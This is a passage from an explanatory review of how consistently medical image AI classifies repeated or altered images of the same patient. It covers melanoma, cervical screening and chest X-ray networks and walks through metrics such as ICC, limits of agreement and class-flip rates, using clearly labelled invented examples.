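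Their next test avoids this problem because every version comes from the same file. They rotated each image, flipped it horizontally and changed its brightness and contrast. At the same threshold, 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%) received different diagnoses for different versions. Across all the test sets, the share ranged from 6.5% to 22%. This surprised the researchers because they had trained the networks on images altered in the same ways. They suggest it happens because a lesion can appear at infinitely many angles and training covers only some of them. This fits Azulay and Weiss's finding that augmentation helps mainly with the changes used in training.

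The dermatologists judged each lesion once, from the one or two photographs that represented it best, so the study gives no comparable rate for people. Haggenmüller cites studies in which pathologists disagreed with one another on up to 25% of melanoma classifications, but that figure compares different people looking at the same tissue. A doctor who saw a second photograph of the same mole would probably recognize it.

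### How small shifts add up to many class flips

The digital changes altered the diagnosis for nearly one lesion in six, even though they moved the system's score by a median of only 0.014.

A median does not limit how large the values above it can be. Young and colleagues also report an interquartile range of 0.035, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile of an absolute change must lie between 0 and the median, so the 75th percentile lies between 0.035 and 0.049. At least a quarter of the shifts were therefore 0.035 or larger, more than twice the median, and some may have been much larger. The median is probably low because many lesions score close to 0 or 1, where even a considerable change in the logit hardly changes the score.

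Small shifts also matter for lesions that score near the threshold. A lesion with a score of 0.20 becomes positive after a shift of 0.01, which is less than the median shift, while one with a score of 0.02 needs a shift of 0.19.

The share of lesions counted as inconsistent also depends on the number of altered copies, because Young and colleagues counted a lesion as inconsistent if any of its versions crossed the threshold. If each copy had a 1% chance of changing class, independently of the others, a lesion with 20 copies would have a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of at least one change. If the changes always occurred in the same lesions, only 1% of lesions would be affected. The real system was somewhere in between, since individual lesions often changed diagnosis under several kinds of alteration.

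So the 15.8% is closer to the worst-case rate that Shifman and Weiss measured for shifts, and testing more rotations can only raise it. It is not the share of diagnoses that a random rotation would change.

### Calibration on the same images

Temperature scaling on one set of images can leave a network overconfident on another. Young and colleagues had used it to calibrate their networks on validation data. Judging by those data, the main system should have classified 90.7% of the teledermatology images correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but it classified 77.2% correctly. Every model they tested was also less well calibrated on every test set than on its validation data, even when both came from the same source.

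A better temperature would not make the diagnoses more stable, but unstable diagnoses and overconfident scores both affect the doctor who reads the score. A changed diagnosis does less harm if the doctor could see from a score near the threshold that the case was uncertain, but an overconfident score hides that uncertainty.

The researchers also used a method called the gambler's loss to train networks that could decline to answer, hoping they would do so on difficult images. These networks were no better than the ordinary ones at identifying the cases they would get wrong.

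In another test, the main system classified 132 actinic keratoses and 1,518 seborrheic keratoses, two common skin growths absent from its training data. It could only label them "melanoma" or "nevus", and its confidence was about as high as on real melanomas. Repeated photographs would not necessarily reveal this kind of error, because a network can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Colour balance

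Colour balance depends on the lighting and on how the camera processes the picture. Young and colleagues did not alter it, but Xinyi Du-Harpur of King's College London and her colleagues did, in a letter covered by Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020). The changed colours led their network to classify melanomas as benign nevi, and the researchers found similar weaknesses after retraining it on different data. This matters in ordinary use because clinics have different cameras. Healio also reports that the accuracy of skin cancer networks varied between images from an iPhone, a Samsung device and a digital camera, and that the researchers think colour balance may explain part of the difference.

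### Artificial changes and real repeats

Rotating an image digitally is much easier than photographing a patient again, so it would be useful to know whether a network that is robust to digital changes is also robust to the differences between repeated photographs. Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2021) tested both in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*. They trained three commonly used networks, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG16, to distinguish melanomas from nevi in dermoscopic images.

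For the artificial test, the researchers made 11 copies of a set of images and altered each copy in one way, by changing the orientation, zoom or brightness. They kept the changes small enough that a physician would still recognize the lesion. In six more copies, they combined several changes and made them stronger. For the natural test, they used lesions that doctors had photographed at least twice. Some of these photographs looked so different that they hardly overlapped, so the researchers sorted them by eye into groups of similar pictures and compared only those. A different sorting could have changed the results.

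Maron and colleagues used two measures from Azulay and Weiss: the probability of a class flip and the mean absolute change in the score. They trained each network five times and averaged the results. For ResNet50, the probability of a class flip ranged from 3.5% to 12.2% across the 11 altered sets, and the mean change in the score ranged from 0.029 to 0.112. DenseNet121 was slightly more stable, and VGG16, the oldest design, was the most stable. All three networks had the same final layers, so the differences in stability must come from the convolutional layers before them.

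The AUROC was about 0.9 on the original images and similar on the 11 altered sets, although up to one diagnosis in eight had changed. Someone who compared only the AUROC would have concluded that the alterations did not affect the networks. As with the bird classifiers in the previous section, new errors on some images had replaced earlier errors on others.

The networks were also less stable on images from hospitals and collections that had not contributed to the training data. Developers who measure stability only on held-out images from the same sources as the training data will therefore tend to underestimate how unstable the networks are.

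The researchers then tried three ways to make the networks more stable. The first was stronger data augmentation in training. The second was anti-aliasing, which blurs the feature maps before the network shrinks them. The third was test-time augmentation, which leaves the trained network unchanged. The software makes several altered copies of each new image, the network scores each copy, and the software averages the scores, so one unusually high score has only a small effect on the result. Maron and colleagues used eight copies, made by flipping the image and zooming into its four corners.

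On the artificially altered images, the three methods reduced class flips without lowering the AUROC, and they worked best together. They helped more against rotation and zoom than against changes in brightness. However, anti-aliasing made VGG16 less stable, although it stabilized ResNet50 and DenseNet121.

The benefit was small or absent with real repeated photographs. Only test-time augmentation improved all three networks, and stronger augmentation made ResNet50 slightly less stable. Some lesions received different diagnoses from two nearly identical photographs, whichever method the researchers used. They conclude that a physician may have almost no way to know how to photograph a lesion "correctly" for such a system.

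The gap probably exists because the remedies resemble the artificial test. Flipping and zooming images during training or scoring prepares a network for flipped and zoomed images. Two real photographs can also differ in focus, reflections, pressure on the skin and lens angle, often all at once. An artificial test is still useful for finding unstable networks, but success on it is weak evidence that a remedy will work in a clinic.

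Maron and colleagues found that an ensemble, which averages the scores of separately trained networks, reduced class flips more than any of these methods. An ensemble needs more computation because every network must process the image. Haggenmüller also reprints a later study in which the same group avoided this extra computation by averaging the weights of several networks into one, known as a model soup. It was better calibrated on images from other hospitals and more stable under small changes to the images. However, Young and colleagues' main system was already an ensemble of five networks, so ensembles do not remove the problem.

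### Marketed devices

These networks are research models. A company that sells a diagnostic device may have better training data and may also control the camera. Goessinger, Cerminara and colleagues (2024) studied two commercial networks at University Hospital Basel. They took five successive dermoscopic images of each of 116 moles on the torsos of 66 patients, and had both networks assess the risk of melanoma in each image. The hospital has published the images as *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions*, which anyone can use for non-commercial purposes. The set contains 585 images in 117 series, since one mole appears in two series.

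Public sets of this kind are rare, as Lemay and colleagues pointed out, and this one allows researchers to compare any new network's outputs across images of the same mole. The set is too small to estimate diagnostic sensitivity. The diagnoses also depend partly on the networks under test, because doctors took a biopsy if they suspected melanoma or if a network gave two elevated scores in a row. Experts diagnosed the other moles by consensus, using images from a year later where these existed. Doubts about the benign diagnoses do not affect the measurement of output shifts, which only requires certainty that the images show the same mole.

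The rule of two elevated scores is one way a clinic can compensate for an unstable network. Suppose a benign mole has a 20% chance of an elevated score on each image, and the images are independent. Requiring two elevated scores in a row lowers the chance of an unnecessary biopsy to 4%. If a melanoma has a 90% chance of an elevated score each time, the same rule lowers the chance of detecting it to 81%. In Basel, a doctor's suspicion alone was enough for a biopsy, which limits that loss. The rule would help little with a network that repeats its mistakes, such as Model B in the invented example.

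*Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis* (Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster from Heidelberg, reports a larger test of a single device, Moleanalyzer-Pro, which is certified for medical use in Europe. The researchers took 2,744 images of 385 lesions, about seven per lesion, with a digital dermatoscope under standardized conditions. They varied the magnification between 30× and 40×, rotated the camera in 90-degree steps, and took repeat images with the same settings.

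On the first image of each lesion, the device reached an AUROC of 0.947, with a diagnostic sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 87.8%. Across images of the same lesion, the score changed by an average of 0.102, and the predicted class changed for 7.5% of images. Agreement was highest when the researchers repeated an image without changing the settings. They conclude that the device showed "high robustness", based mainly on an intraclass correlation of 0.872.

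### What an intraclass correlation measures

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) compares the variation among repeated measurements of one thing with the variation among different things. In its simplest form, it is

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance of the lesions' average scores, and V_within is the typical variance among the scores of one lesion's images. If every image of a lesion gets the same score, V_within is zero and the ICC is 1. The ICC is close to 0 when two images of one lesion differ as much as images of two different lesions. A value of 0.872 means that about 13% of the variance in the scores comes from differences between images of the same lesion.

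The ICC therefore depends on the choice of lesions as well as on the network. Suppose a network's scores for repeated images of one lesion have a standard deviation of 0.1. In a clinic that sees a broad mixture of harmless and malignant lesions, the lesions' average scores might have a standard deviation of 0.3. The ICC is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.90. For a specialist who receives only the doubtful cases, the average scores might have a standard deviation of 0.1. The ICC falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.50, although the network's scores for repeated images of one lesion vary as much as before.

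Zimmermann and colleagues used a broad mixture of lesions, about 81% of them benign. More than half of all the lesions were diagnosed by expert consensus rather than biopsy, which suggests that many looked harmless. The device also generally scored malignant lesions higher than benign ones, with an AUROC of 0.947. Widely separated scores raise V_between and therefore the ICC. The ICC would probably be lower among the borderline lesions for which doctors most want a second opinion.

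Predictions can also reverse completely for some lesions even when the ICC is high. In an invented example, a network scores two images of each of 100 lesions. It gives 73 lesions 0.1 both times, 20 lesions 0.9 both times, and the other seven 0.1 on one image and 0.9 on the other. The average change is 0.056 and the ICC is about 0.81, but seven lesions receive opposite and apparently confident diagnoses.

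So an ICC of 0.872 and a changed class in one image out of 13 can easily come from the same data. The ICC shows that the scores depend mostly on which lesion was photographed. The rate of class changes shows how often a new picture would lead to different advice, which is more useful for a patient to know. Verbal labels for the ICC add little, since researchers disagree about the cutoffs. Zimmermann and colleagues call 0.872 "excellent", but it would only be "good" under another common convention. The average change of 0.102 is near the top of the range that Maron and colleagues found for ResNet50 and presented as evidence of a problem. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge the changed diagnoses and recommend the device only as support for a doctor's judgement.

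The 7.5% looks much better than the 30% that Young and colleagues found, but the studies counted different things.

| Test | What counts as a change | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young and colleagues, photographs from one visit | Any of a lesion's photographs disagree | 30% of lesions |
| Young and colleagues, digital changes | Any version of a lesion's image disagrees | 15.8% of lesions |
| Maron and colleagues, ResNet50, single digital changes | The altered image gets a different class | 3.5% to 12.2% of images |
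| Zimmermann and colleagues, repeated device images | A further image gets a different class | 7.5% of images |

The Heidelberg rate can be converted roughly to a rate per lesion. Each lesion has seven images, and six of them are compared with the first. If 7.5% of these comparisons show a change, the share of lesions affected ranges from 7.5%, if the changes always involve the same lesions, to six times that, or 45%, if every change involves a different lesion. The device may well be more stable than Young and colleagues' system, especially as a fixed camera removes much of the variation between photographs, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

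### Averaging several photographs

If a second photograph can change the diagnosis, a clinic might take several and combine them. Hekler, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification*, tested this on 656 suspicious lesions from eight German university hospitals. Pathologists had confirmed 293 as melanomas and 363 as nevi. Dermatologists photographed each lesion six times with a dermatoscope attached to an iPhone, varying the angle, the position and whether the light was polarized. The researchers used a ConvNeXt network they had trained on 29,562 public images.

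The study compared three inputs to the network: one randomly chosen photograph of a lesion, that photograph with five artificially altered copies, and that photograph with the other five real ones. The final score was the unweighted average of the image scores. Using altered copies is called test-time augmentation, so the comparison shows how much more real photographs help than altered copies do.

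| Measure | One photograph | One photograph and five altered copies | Six real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.905 | 0.929 | 0.930 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.131 | 0.086 | 0.072 |

Altered copies were as good as real photographs for the AUROC. The researchers report the difference between 0.929 and 0.930 as highly significant, but when they repeated the analysis with other randomly chosen first photographs, the altered copies sometimes had the higher AUROC. They conclude that there is no practical difference. Young and colleagues had found no gain in AUROC from test-time augmentation, so its effect on accuracy seems to depend on the network and the images.

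Calibration improved with both methods, and somewhat more with real photographs. An average cannot be more extreme than the most extreme score in it, and when the scores differ between photographs, it moves towards the middle. This helps when a network is overconfident. However, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner later found that the same group of networks, ConvNeXt, was underconfident on everyday photographs.

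Averaging can also make calibration worse. Model A from the first section, which scores every image either 0.8 or 0.2, is perfectly calibrated on single images. Averaging its scores for two images of the same lesion raises its AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.90. But when both images score 0.8, the average is still 0.8, while the true probability of melanoma is 94%. The expected calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.10. A clinic that starts averaging scores across photographs should therefore recalibrate the averages and check its decision threshold.

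Hekler and colleagues measured stability by the maximum confidence change, which is the difference between the highest and lowest scores a lesion receives over several attempts. For example, scores of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.35 give a maximum confidence change of 0.12. Attempts that used several real photographs could not share them, so the six available images allowed three attempts with two photographs each or two attempts with three.

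Over three attempts, using two photographs per score instead of one reduced the average maximum change from 0.149 to 0.115, or by 23%. Over two attempts, using three photographs instead of one reduced it from 0.094 to 0.066, or by 30%. If the deviations between photographs were independent and normally distributed, averaging would have produced larger reductions of 29% and 42%. Hekler and colleagues did not report how many diagnoses changed, and that number cannot be inferred from the maximum change.

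Altered copies brought no such improvement. When the researchers repeated the analysis with different first photographs, the maximum change over three attempts was between 0.153 and 0.164 with altered copies and between 0.143 and 0.153 with single photographs. Hekler and colleagues explain that an altered copy contains no new information about the lesion. A reflection or hair that hides part of a melanoma hides the same part in every copy, but another photograph may show that part.

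This seems to conflict with Maron and colleagues' finding that test-time augmentation always helped a little with real photographs. The two studies used different measures and made their copies differently. Maron and colleagues gave every image the same eight fixed alterations. Hekler and colleagues chose the rotation, zoom, brightness and distortion at random, and used only two or three images per score in the stability test. With so few images, the random alterations may have added about as much variation as the averaging removed. If so, a larger, fixed set of copies could do better, though it still could not show a part of the lesion that was not in the original photograph.

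Real photographs may have an advantage partly because they mix polarized and ordinary light, which show different structures in the skin. A clinic that took six pictures with the same light might gain less. The test included only melanomas and nevi, and about 95% of patients had one of the three lightest of the six standard skin types, so the results may not hold for other diagnoses or darker skin.

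Accuracy and calibration improved with the first additional photograph and kept improving as the researchers added more. But taking six pictures of every suspicious mole would take too much of a doctor's time. In the published version of the study, the researchers suggest recording a short video of the lesion instead, so that software could extract as many frames as needed.

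## Cervical screening and scores of 0.01 and 0.98 for one patient

Lemay and colleagues trained a network to detect precancer, abnormal tissue that can turn into cancer if untreated, in photographs of the cervix. For one woman with precancer, the network gave two photographs from the same visit scores of 0.01 and 0.98. A clinic that relied on the first score would have confidently told her she didn't have precancer and sent her home.

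These scores correspond to logits of −4.6 and 3.9, a difference of about 8.5. The researchers chose the pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such jumps are.

Their explanation that training discourages scores near 0.5 needs qualifying, because cross-entropy also penalizes confident errors. Suppose 100 training images look much the same and 50 of them show precancer. Scoring every image 0.5 gives an average cross-entropy of 0.69, while scoring them 0.01 or 0.99 at random gives about 2.3, which is worse. But a large network can beat both by using incidental details, such as reflections, that separate the 50 diseased images from the others. It can then give every image the correct extreme score, which lowers the cross-entropy to 0.01. In a new photograph, those details are unrelated to disease but can still push the score close to 0 or 1.

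This network was also trained without doubtful cases. A third of the study's cervical images were labelled "grey zone", meaning the signs of precancer were equivocal, and the researchers left these out of their two-class models.

### Repeated images in four diseases

Cervical screening was one of four tasks. The others were grading knee osteoarthritis on X-rays, breast density on mammograms, and retinopathy of prematurity (an eye disease of babies born early) on retinal photographs. In all four, severity is continuous, and doctors divide it into classes for convenience.

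For each task, Lemay and colleagues trained four types of model. A binary model gives one probability, and a multi-class model gives a probability for each grade. An ordinal model makes a series of yes-or-no predictions about whether the disease is worse than grade 0, worse than grade 1 and so on. A regression model estimates severity directly as a number. To compare the models, the researchers converted each output into a severity score. For example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for grades 0, 1 and 2 give a severity of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1.

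The cervical images came from 1,760 women, most of whom had two photographs taken in one session. Of the four tests, this one is the closest to retaking a picture. The breast and retinal tests compared different standard views, which can contain different information. The retinal networks had also trained on only one of the three views in their test. The instability in these two tasks is therefore partly due to a harder test.

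The knee dataset had no repeats, so the researchers mirrored each X-ray. They had also used mirrored images in training, so the answers should hardly have changed. The ordinary five-class model still gave 25% of the knees a different grade.

### Limits of agreement

Lemay and colleagues drew Bland-Altman plots to show how far apart repeated scores were. Each point represents one patient, with the average of the patient's scores on the horizontal axis and the difference between them on the vertical axis. Two horizontal lines, the 95% limits of agreement, enclose about 95% of the differences. Kim and colleagues had earlier calculated these limits for repeated chest X-rays.

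Six invented patients show how the calculation works:

| Patient | First score | Second score | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

The differences average 0.01 and have a standard deviation of 0.163. For normally distributed differences, the limits lie 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average, here at −0.31 and 0.33. Patients 3 and 4 account for nearly all of this width, and the differences for the other four are close to zero. We cannot tell from the limits alone whether a network is moderately unstable for all patients or very unstable for a few.

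Observed differences often include a few very large values and do not follow a normal distribution. Lemay and colleagues therefore took the limits from the percentiles of the differences and reported them as a share of the whole scale. They also reported the disagreement rate, the share of patients whose images from one session fell into different classes.

In their plots, the points form an arch, with small differences at both ends and large ones in the middle. Part of this is arithmetic, since two scores that average 0.05 can differ by at most 0.10, while two that average 0.50 can differ by up to 1. But arithmetic does not explain why so few patients in the middle had small differences. If the networks had identified borderline cases as borderline, many patients would have had two scores near 0.5, and their points would have filled the space under the arch.

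### Monte Carlo dropout

Lemay and colleagues tried to fill that space with Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016. The method continues to use dropout, the random removal of units, after training. In the cervical networks, each dropout layer had a 10% chance of removing each feature map.

The software sends the same photograph through the network many times, each time with different feature maps missing, and averages the resulting scores.

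Suppose five passes give one photograph scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, and another photograph of the same cervix 0.3, 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3. The averages are 0.58 and 0.44. Single passes can differ widely, but the averages are close together and show that the case is uncertain. The two photographs would still get different diagnoses at a threshold of 0.5. Averaging passes resembles the ensembles that stabilized melanoma classifiers, except that all the versions come from one trained network.

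The researchers used 50 passes but found no further gain in repeatability after about 20. Networks trained with dropout were also more repeatable than those trained without it when dropout was off during testing, which requires no extra computation.

The same file can get slightly different scores because the removal is random. If single passes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 20 passes still has a standard error of 0.045. A developer can avoid this variation by using the same sequence of random removals for every image.

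The table compares the ordinary binary models with those that used Monte Carlo dropout.

| Task | Disagreement rate | Limits of agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervix | 23% → 13% | 0.68 → 0.33 | 73% → 75% |
| Knee | 5% → 2% | 0.27 → 0.11 | 95% → 95% |
| Breast density | 22% → 19% | 0.58 → 0.48 | 84% → 85% |
| Retinopathy | 31% → 25% | 0.88 → 0.55 | 81% → 85% |

If the limits are plus-or-minus figures, 95% of the women had two cervical scores within 0.68 of each other before the change and within 0.33 after it. Temperature scaling would only have compressed the scale, but Monte Carlo dropout also lowered the disagreement rate.

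The cervical model's gain in accuracy is less certain because each accuracy figure has a margin of error of three percentage points. The researchers also trained each network only once, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the smaller changes.

Calibration also seemed to improve. The Brier score fell by an average of 0.031, though better discrimination could explain part of the drop. The calibration curves, which plot observed frequencies against predicted probabilities, also moved closer to the diagonal of perfect calibration.

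### Where the method failed

Monte Carlo dropout was unreliable for regression models. In retinopathy, the disagreement rate rose from 16% to 47% and accuracy fell from 86% to 79%, while the limits of agreement stayed at 0.33. Dropout probably moved many scores closer to the fixed cut-offs between grades, where shifts of the same size change the predicted grade more often. For knees, the limits narrowed from 0.16 to 0.07, but accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. For breast density, repeatability hardly changed and accuracy fell by three percentage points.

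The cervical regression model is harder to judge because Lemay and colleagues write that Monte Carlo dropout did not make it more repeatable, but their results table shows disagreement falling from 31% to 19%.

Regression models had less room to improve because they were usually already more repeatable than multi-class and ordinal models. For the cervix, the ordinary regression model had limits of 0.29 and the three-class model had limits of 0.50. But the regression model assigned the correct class only 44% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three equally common classes. A model that put every woman in the grey zone would be perfectly repeatable but useless, so repeatability has to be judged together with accuracy.

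### From an AUROC of 0.91 to a test of repeatability

The cervical networks are part of a programme led by the US National Cancer Institute. In places without laboratories, health workers often put dilute acetic acid on the cervix and look for patches that turn white. This is cheap, but examiners often disagree and confuse precancer with harmless changes. Automated visual evaluation (AVE) instead uses a network to assess a photograph of the cervix.

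AVE's first results came from *An Observational Study of Deep Learning and Automated Evaluation of Cervical Images* (2019), which used archived photographs from 9,406 women in Costa Rica. Researchers had followed the women for seven years, with cancer registry data for up to 18. AVE reached an AUROC of 0.91 for precancer and cancer, compared with 0.69 for the original expert readings of the photographs and 0.71 for conventional cytology, the examination of cell samples under a microscope. NIH wrote in a news release, *AI approach outperformed human experts in identifying cervical precancer* (2019), that the method could revolutionize screening.

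Two years later, researchers from the programme were more cautious. In *The development of “automated visual evaluation” for cervical cancer screening*, Desai, Befano and colleagues (2021) described a binary network with an AUROC of 0.94 on the images its developers had used to tune it, but only 0.86 on images from the same study that they had held back completely. Networks also looked better when the test contained only clear cases. A network not specifically trained on equivocal images tended to give "extremely erratic predictions" for them, and doctors most need help with these cases.

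Desai and colleagues called reproducibility the first requirement for AVE, which they compared to a thermometer that should give the same reading when used twice on the same patient. They asked developers to measure and report how their networks handle near-duplicate photographs. They also warned that the raw scores are not true estimates of risk.

The programme then made repeatability its first criterion for choosing a network. For *Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening* (2023), Ahmed, Befano and colleagues combined 17,013 images of 9,462 women from five studies. They trained networks with many combinations of architecture, training objective and other design choices, then eliminated designs in stages.

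The first stage used the quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement between classifications of different photographs of the same woman. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With three classes, a disagreement between normal and precancer counts four times as much as one between normal and the grey zone. Training without dropout failed at this stage, as did one of the four architectures and two of the four training objectives.

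The second stage considered diagnostic sensitivity and specificity, and errors that confused normal with precancer. It eliminated the Swin Transformer, the most repeatable architecture after adjusting for the other design choices. The third stage tested whether a network added information beyond a woman's type of human papillomavirus (HPV), the infection that causes nearly all cervical cancers.

The winning model was a DenseNet121 with Monte Carlo dropout and three output classes. On a second test set, it classified 5.9% of precancers as normal and 4.2% of normal cases as precancer. It classified one photograph of a woman as normal and another of the same woman as precancer 0.69% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a comparable binary network without Monte Carlo dropout.

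Much of this improvement comes from the third class. A binary network must classify an uncertain case as normal or precancerous, whereas a three-class network can put it in the grey zone. Training encouraged this by penalizing errors between normal and precancer most heavily. Women in the grey zone still need further examination, which is scarce in the places AVE is meant for.

### What a repeatable network can cost

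Adding Monte Carlo dropout to the binary network narrowed its limits of agreement from 0.617 to 0.366, but its overall error rate rose from 21.8% to 25.7%. The network missed fewer precancers but misclassified more normal cases as precancer. Lemay and colleagues had found that the same method slightly improved accuracy. Because these results differ, developers cannot assume that a more repeatable network will also be more accurate.

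Ten networks passed all three stages. The one that missed the fewest precancers was also the least repeatable.

| Measure | Chosen network | Network with fewest missed precancers |
|---|---|---|
| Precancers called normal | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Normal cases called precancer | 4.2% | 13.8% |
| Opposite diagnoses for one woman | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Gain in AUROC over HPV type alone, screening population | 0.164 | 0.076 |
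| Gain in AUROC over HPV type alone, all five studies | 0.019 | 0.046 |

The chosen network missed twice as many precancers as the other. The percentages fit a test set with 171 precancers, so the chosen network probably missed ten and the other five, a difference that could easily change with a different sample. The other network also labelled more cases as precancer overall. A fairer comparison would set both networks to the same false-alarm rate and then count the missed precancers.

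It is also unclear how much the low rate of false alarms would help in practice. The programme plans to photograph only women who have tested positive for HPV, but almost all of the women labelled normal had tested negative. The last two rows of the table are more relevant to this plan because they cover only HPV-positive women. In the Costa Rican cohort, which best resembles a screening population, the chosen network added more to HPV type than the less repeatable network did. The less repeatable network added more across all five studies, which included many women referred to specialist clinics. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so neither network is clearly better at finding precancer among HPV-positive women.

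A screening programme may see a woman only once in many years, so missing a precancer can be worse than giving an inconsistent answer. Selecting networks for repeatability first is easiest to defend when the remaining networks perform about equally well. If an unstable network finds clearly more disease, taking several photographs of each woman may be better than rejecting the network.

### A new phone

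The chosen network was next tested on images from a device that had not been used in its training. Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, collected 1,669 images of 580 women in six countries, all taken with a Samsung Galaxy J8 smartphone. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.65 for separating normal cases from the rest, and from 0.82 to 0.60 for separating precancer from the rest. The network classified none of the images as normal.

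The network's limits of agreement widened from 0.24 to 0.36, which the researchers still considered strong repeatability. But a network that never outputs "normal" cannot classify one photograph as normal and the next as precancer, so it avoids the most serious disagreements even if its classifications are wrong. A clinic that checked the new phone only by taking each picture twice might have concluded that the system was working.

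Ahmed and colleagues then retrained the network with growing numbers of smartphone images and tested each version on 230 other women. One early version, whose training included 13 women with precancer photographed on the new phone, misclassified 65.7% of cases but never gave opposite diagnoses for the same woman. With 70 such women, misclassifications fell to 27.8%, but the network became less repeatable. Opposite diagnoses rose to 1.9%, and the limits of agreement widened slightly, from 0.3 to 0.4.

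With enough smartphone images in training, the AUROC levelled off at around 0.9. Part of this performance may have come from recognizing where a photograph was taken. All 154 Brazilian women had precancer, and they made up most of the precancer cases, so any visual feature peculiar to the Brazilian clinic would have helped the network identify precancer. When the researchers excluded Bolivian images from training and then tested on them, the AUROC was only 0.70 for normal cases and 0.79 for precancer. However, images from different countries did not form separate groups in the original network's internal features, which suggests that differences between clinics were small compared with differences between devices.

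### Results from nine countries

*Design of the HPV-automated visual evaluation (PAVE) study* describes a test of AVE as part of a complete screening strategy. Women first collect their own samples for an HPV test. For those who test positive, the virus type and the AVE result together determine the estimated risk, so that clinics can concentrate treatment on the women most likely to need it. In the first phase, AVE results do not affect anyone's care.

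*Novel screening and triage approach to detect cervical precancer* (De Sanjosé and the PAVE Consortium, 2026) presented field results in June 2026 from a study that enrolled 50,450 women in nine countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Clinics photographed HPV-positive women with a mobile colposcope, a portable magnifying camera, and took biopsies. Complete data were available for 7,535 of them. The disease of interest, CIN3+ (the most advanced grade of precancer, or cancer itself), was present in 5.9% of women who were HIV-negative or did not know their status, and in 12.2% of women living with HIV.

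Women with the least dangerous HPV types and a normal AVE result had a 1.8% risk of CIN3+. The risk was 42.6% for women living with HIV who had a severe AVE result and HPV16, the most dangerous type. These groups differ in virus type, HIV status and AVE result, so the difference in risk does not show how much AVE contributed. But the consortium reports that AVE predicted risk independently of virus type and that combining the two worked better than using either alone.

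These results are for groups of women. The conference abstract gives no figure for repeatability, so it doesn't show how many women would move to a different risk group if a nurse took the photograph again.

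## Chest X-ray models with a stable AUROC and unstable patient scores

When a developer retrains the same network, its weights come out slightly different, and it gives each patient a somewhat different score from the same image. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) measured these differences in *Individual predictions matter* by training one chest X-ray network 50 times.

The researchers made 50 copies of CheXNet, a DenseNet121 that detects 14 findings on chest X-rays, including pneumonia, air around the lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (effusion). Every copy started with the same weights from ImageNet and was then trained on the same 78,468 X-rays. Training software feeds images to a network in small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. The copies differed only in the order of the batches.

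### How far one patient's scores spread

All 50 copies then scored the same 22,433 test X-rays. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, was nearly the same for every copy. For pneumonia, it averaged 0.760, and the 48 values between the highest and lowest fell within a range of 0.023.

The scores of individual X-rays varied much more. Zech and colleagues calculated three figures for each X-ray and finding, and averaged them over the whole test set:

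- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the 50 scores divided by their mean. It averaged 0.543. An X-ray with a mean score of 0.10 and this coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.054.
- The log ratio is the natural logarithm of the highest score divided by the lowest. It averaged 2.45, which corresponds to a factor of about 11.6. One copy might give an X-ray a score of 0.01 and another copy 0.116.
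- The percentile range shows how far an X-ray moves in the ranking of all scores for a finding. The average distance between its highest and lowest position was 43 percentile points. One X-ray was at the 48th percentile for pneumonia with one copy and at the 95th with another.

The table compares the stability of the AUROC with that of the individual scores. Its third column gives the range of the AUROC without the copies that had the highest and lowest values.

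| Finding | Mean AUROC | Range of AUROC | Typical ratio of highest to lowest score | Mean percentile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.883 | 0.004 | 11 | 31 points |
| Infiltration | 0.712 | 0.009 | 4 | 43 points |
| Pneumonia | 0.760 | 0.023 | 6 | 45 points |
| Pneumothorax | 0.873 | 0.012 | 24 | 47 points |

The ratios and percentile ranges compare the highest and lowest of 50 scores. Two randomly chosen copies would usually differ much less, and training more copies would push the extremes further apart.

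Most of the scores were also very low, with an average of 0.012 for pneumonia, so a patient's score could rise sixfold and still be far below any likely decision threshold. The changes inside the network are still considerable. For scores this low, the log ratio nearly equals the difference between the logits, and a logit difference of 2.45 would move a score from 0.50 to 0.92.

The percentile range may also have a weakness, because Zech and colleagues seem to have ranked each score among the scores from all 50 copies together. If so, a copy that scored every patient a little higher would raise all their percentiles without changing their order within that copy. The study also used no decision threshold, so it gives no rate of class flips.

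### How patients change places

An invented example with six patients shows how two models can have the same AUROC and disagree about who is ill.

| Patient | Diagnosis | Score from first model | Score from second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ill | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | Ill | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | Ill | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | Healthy | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| E | Healthy | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| F | Healthy | 0.1 | 0.2 |

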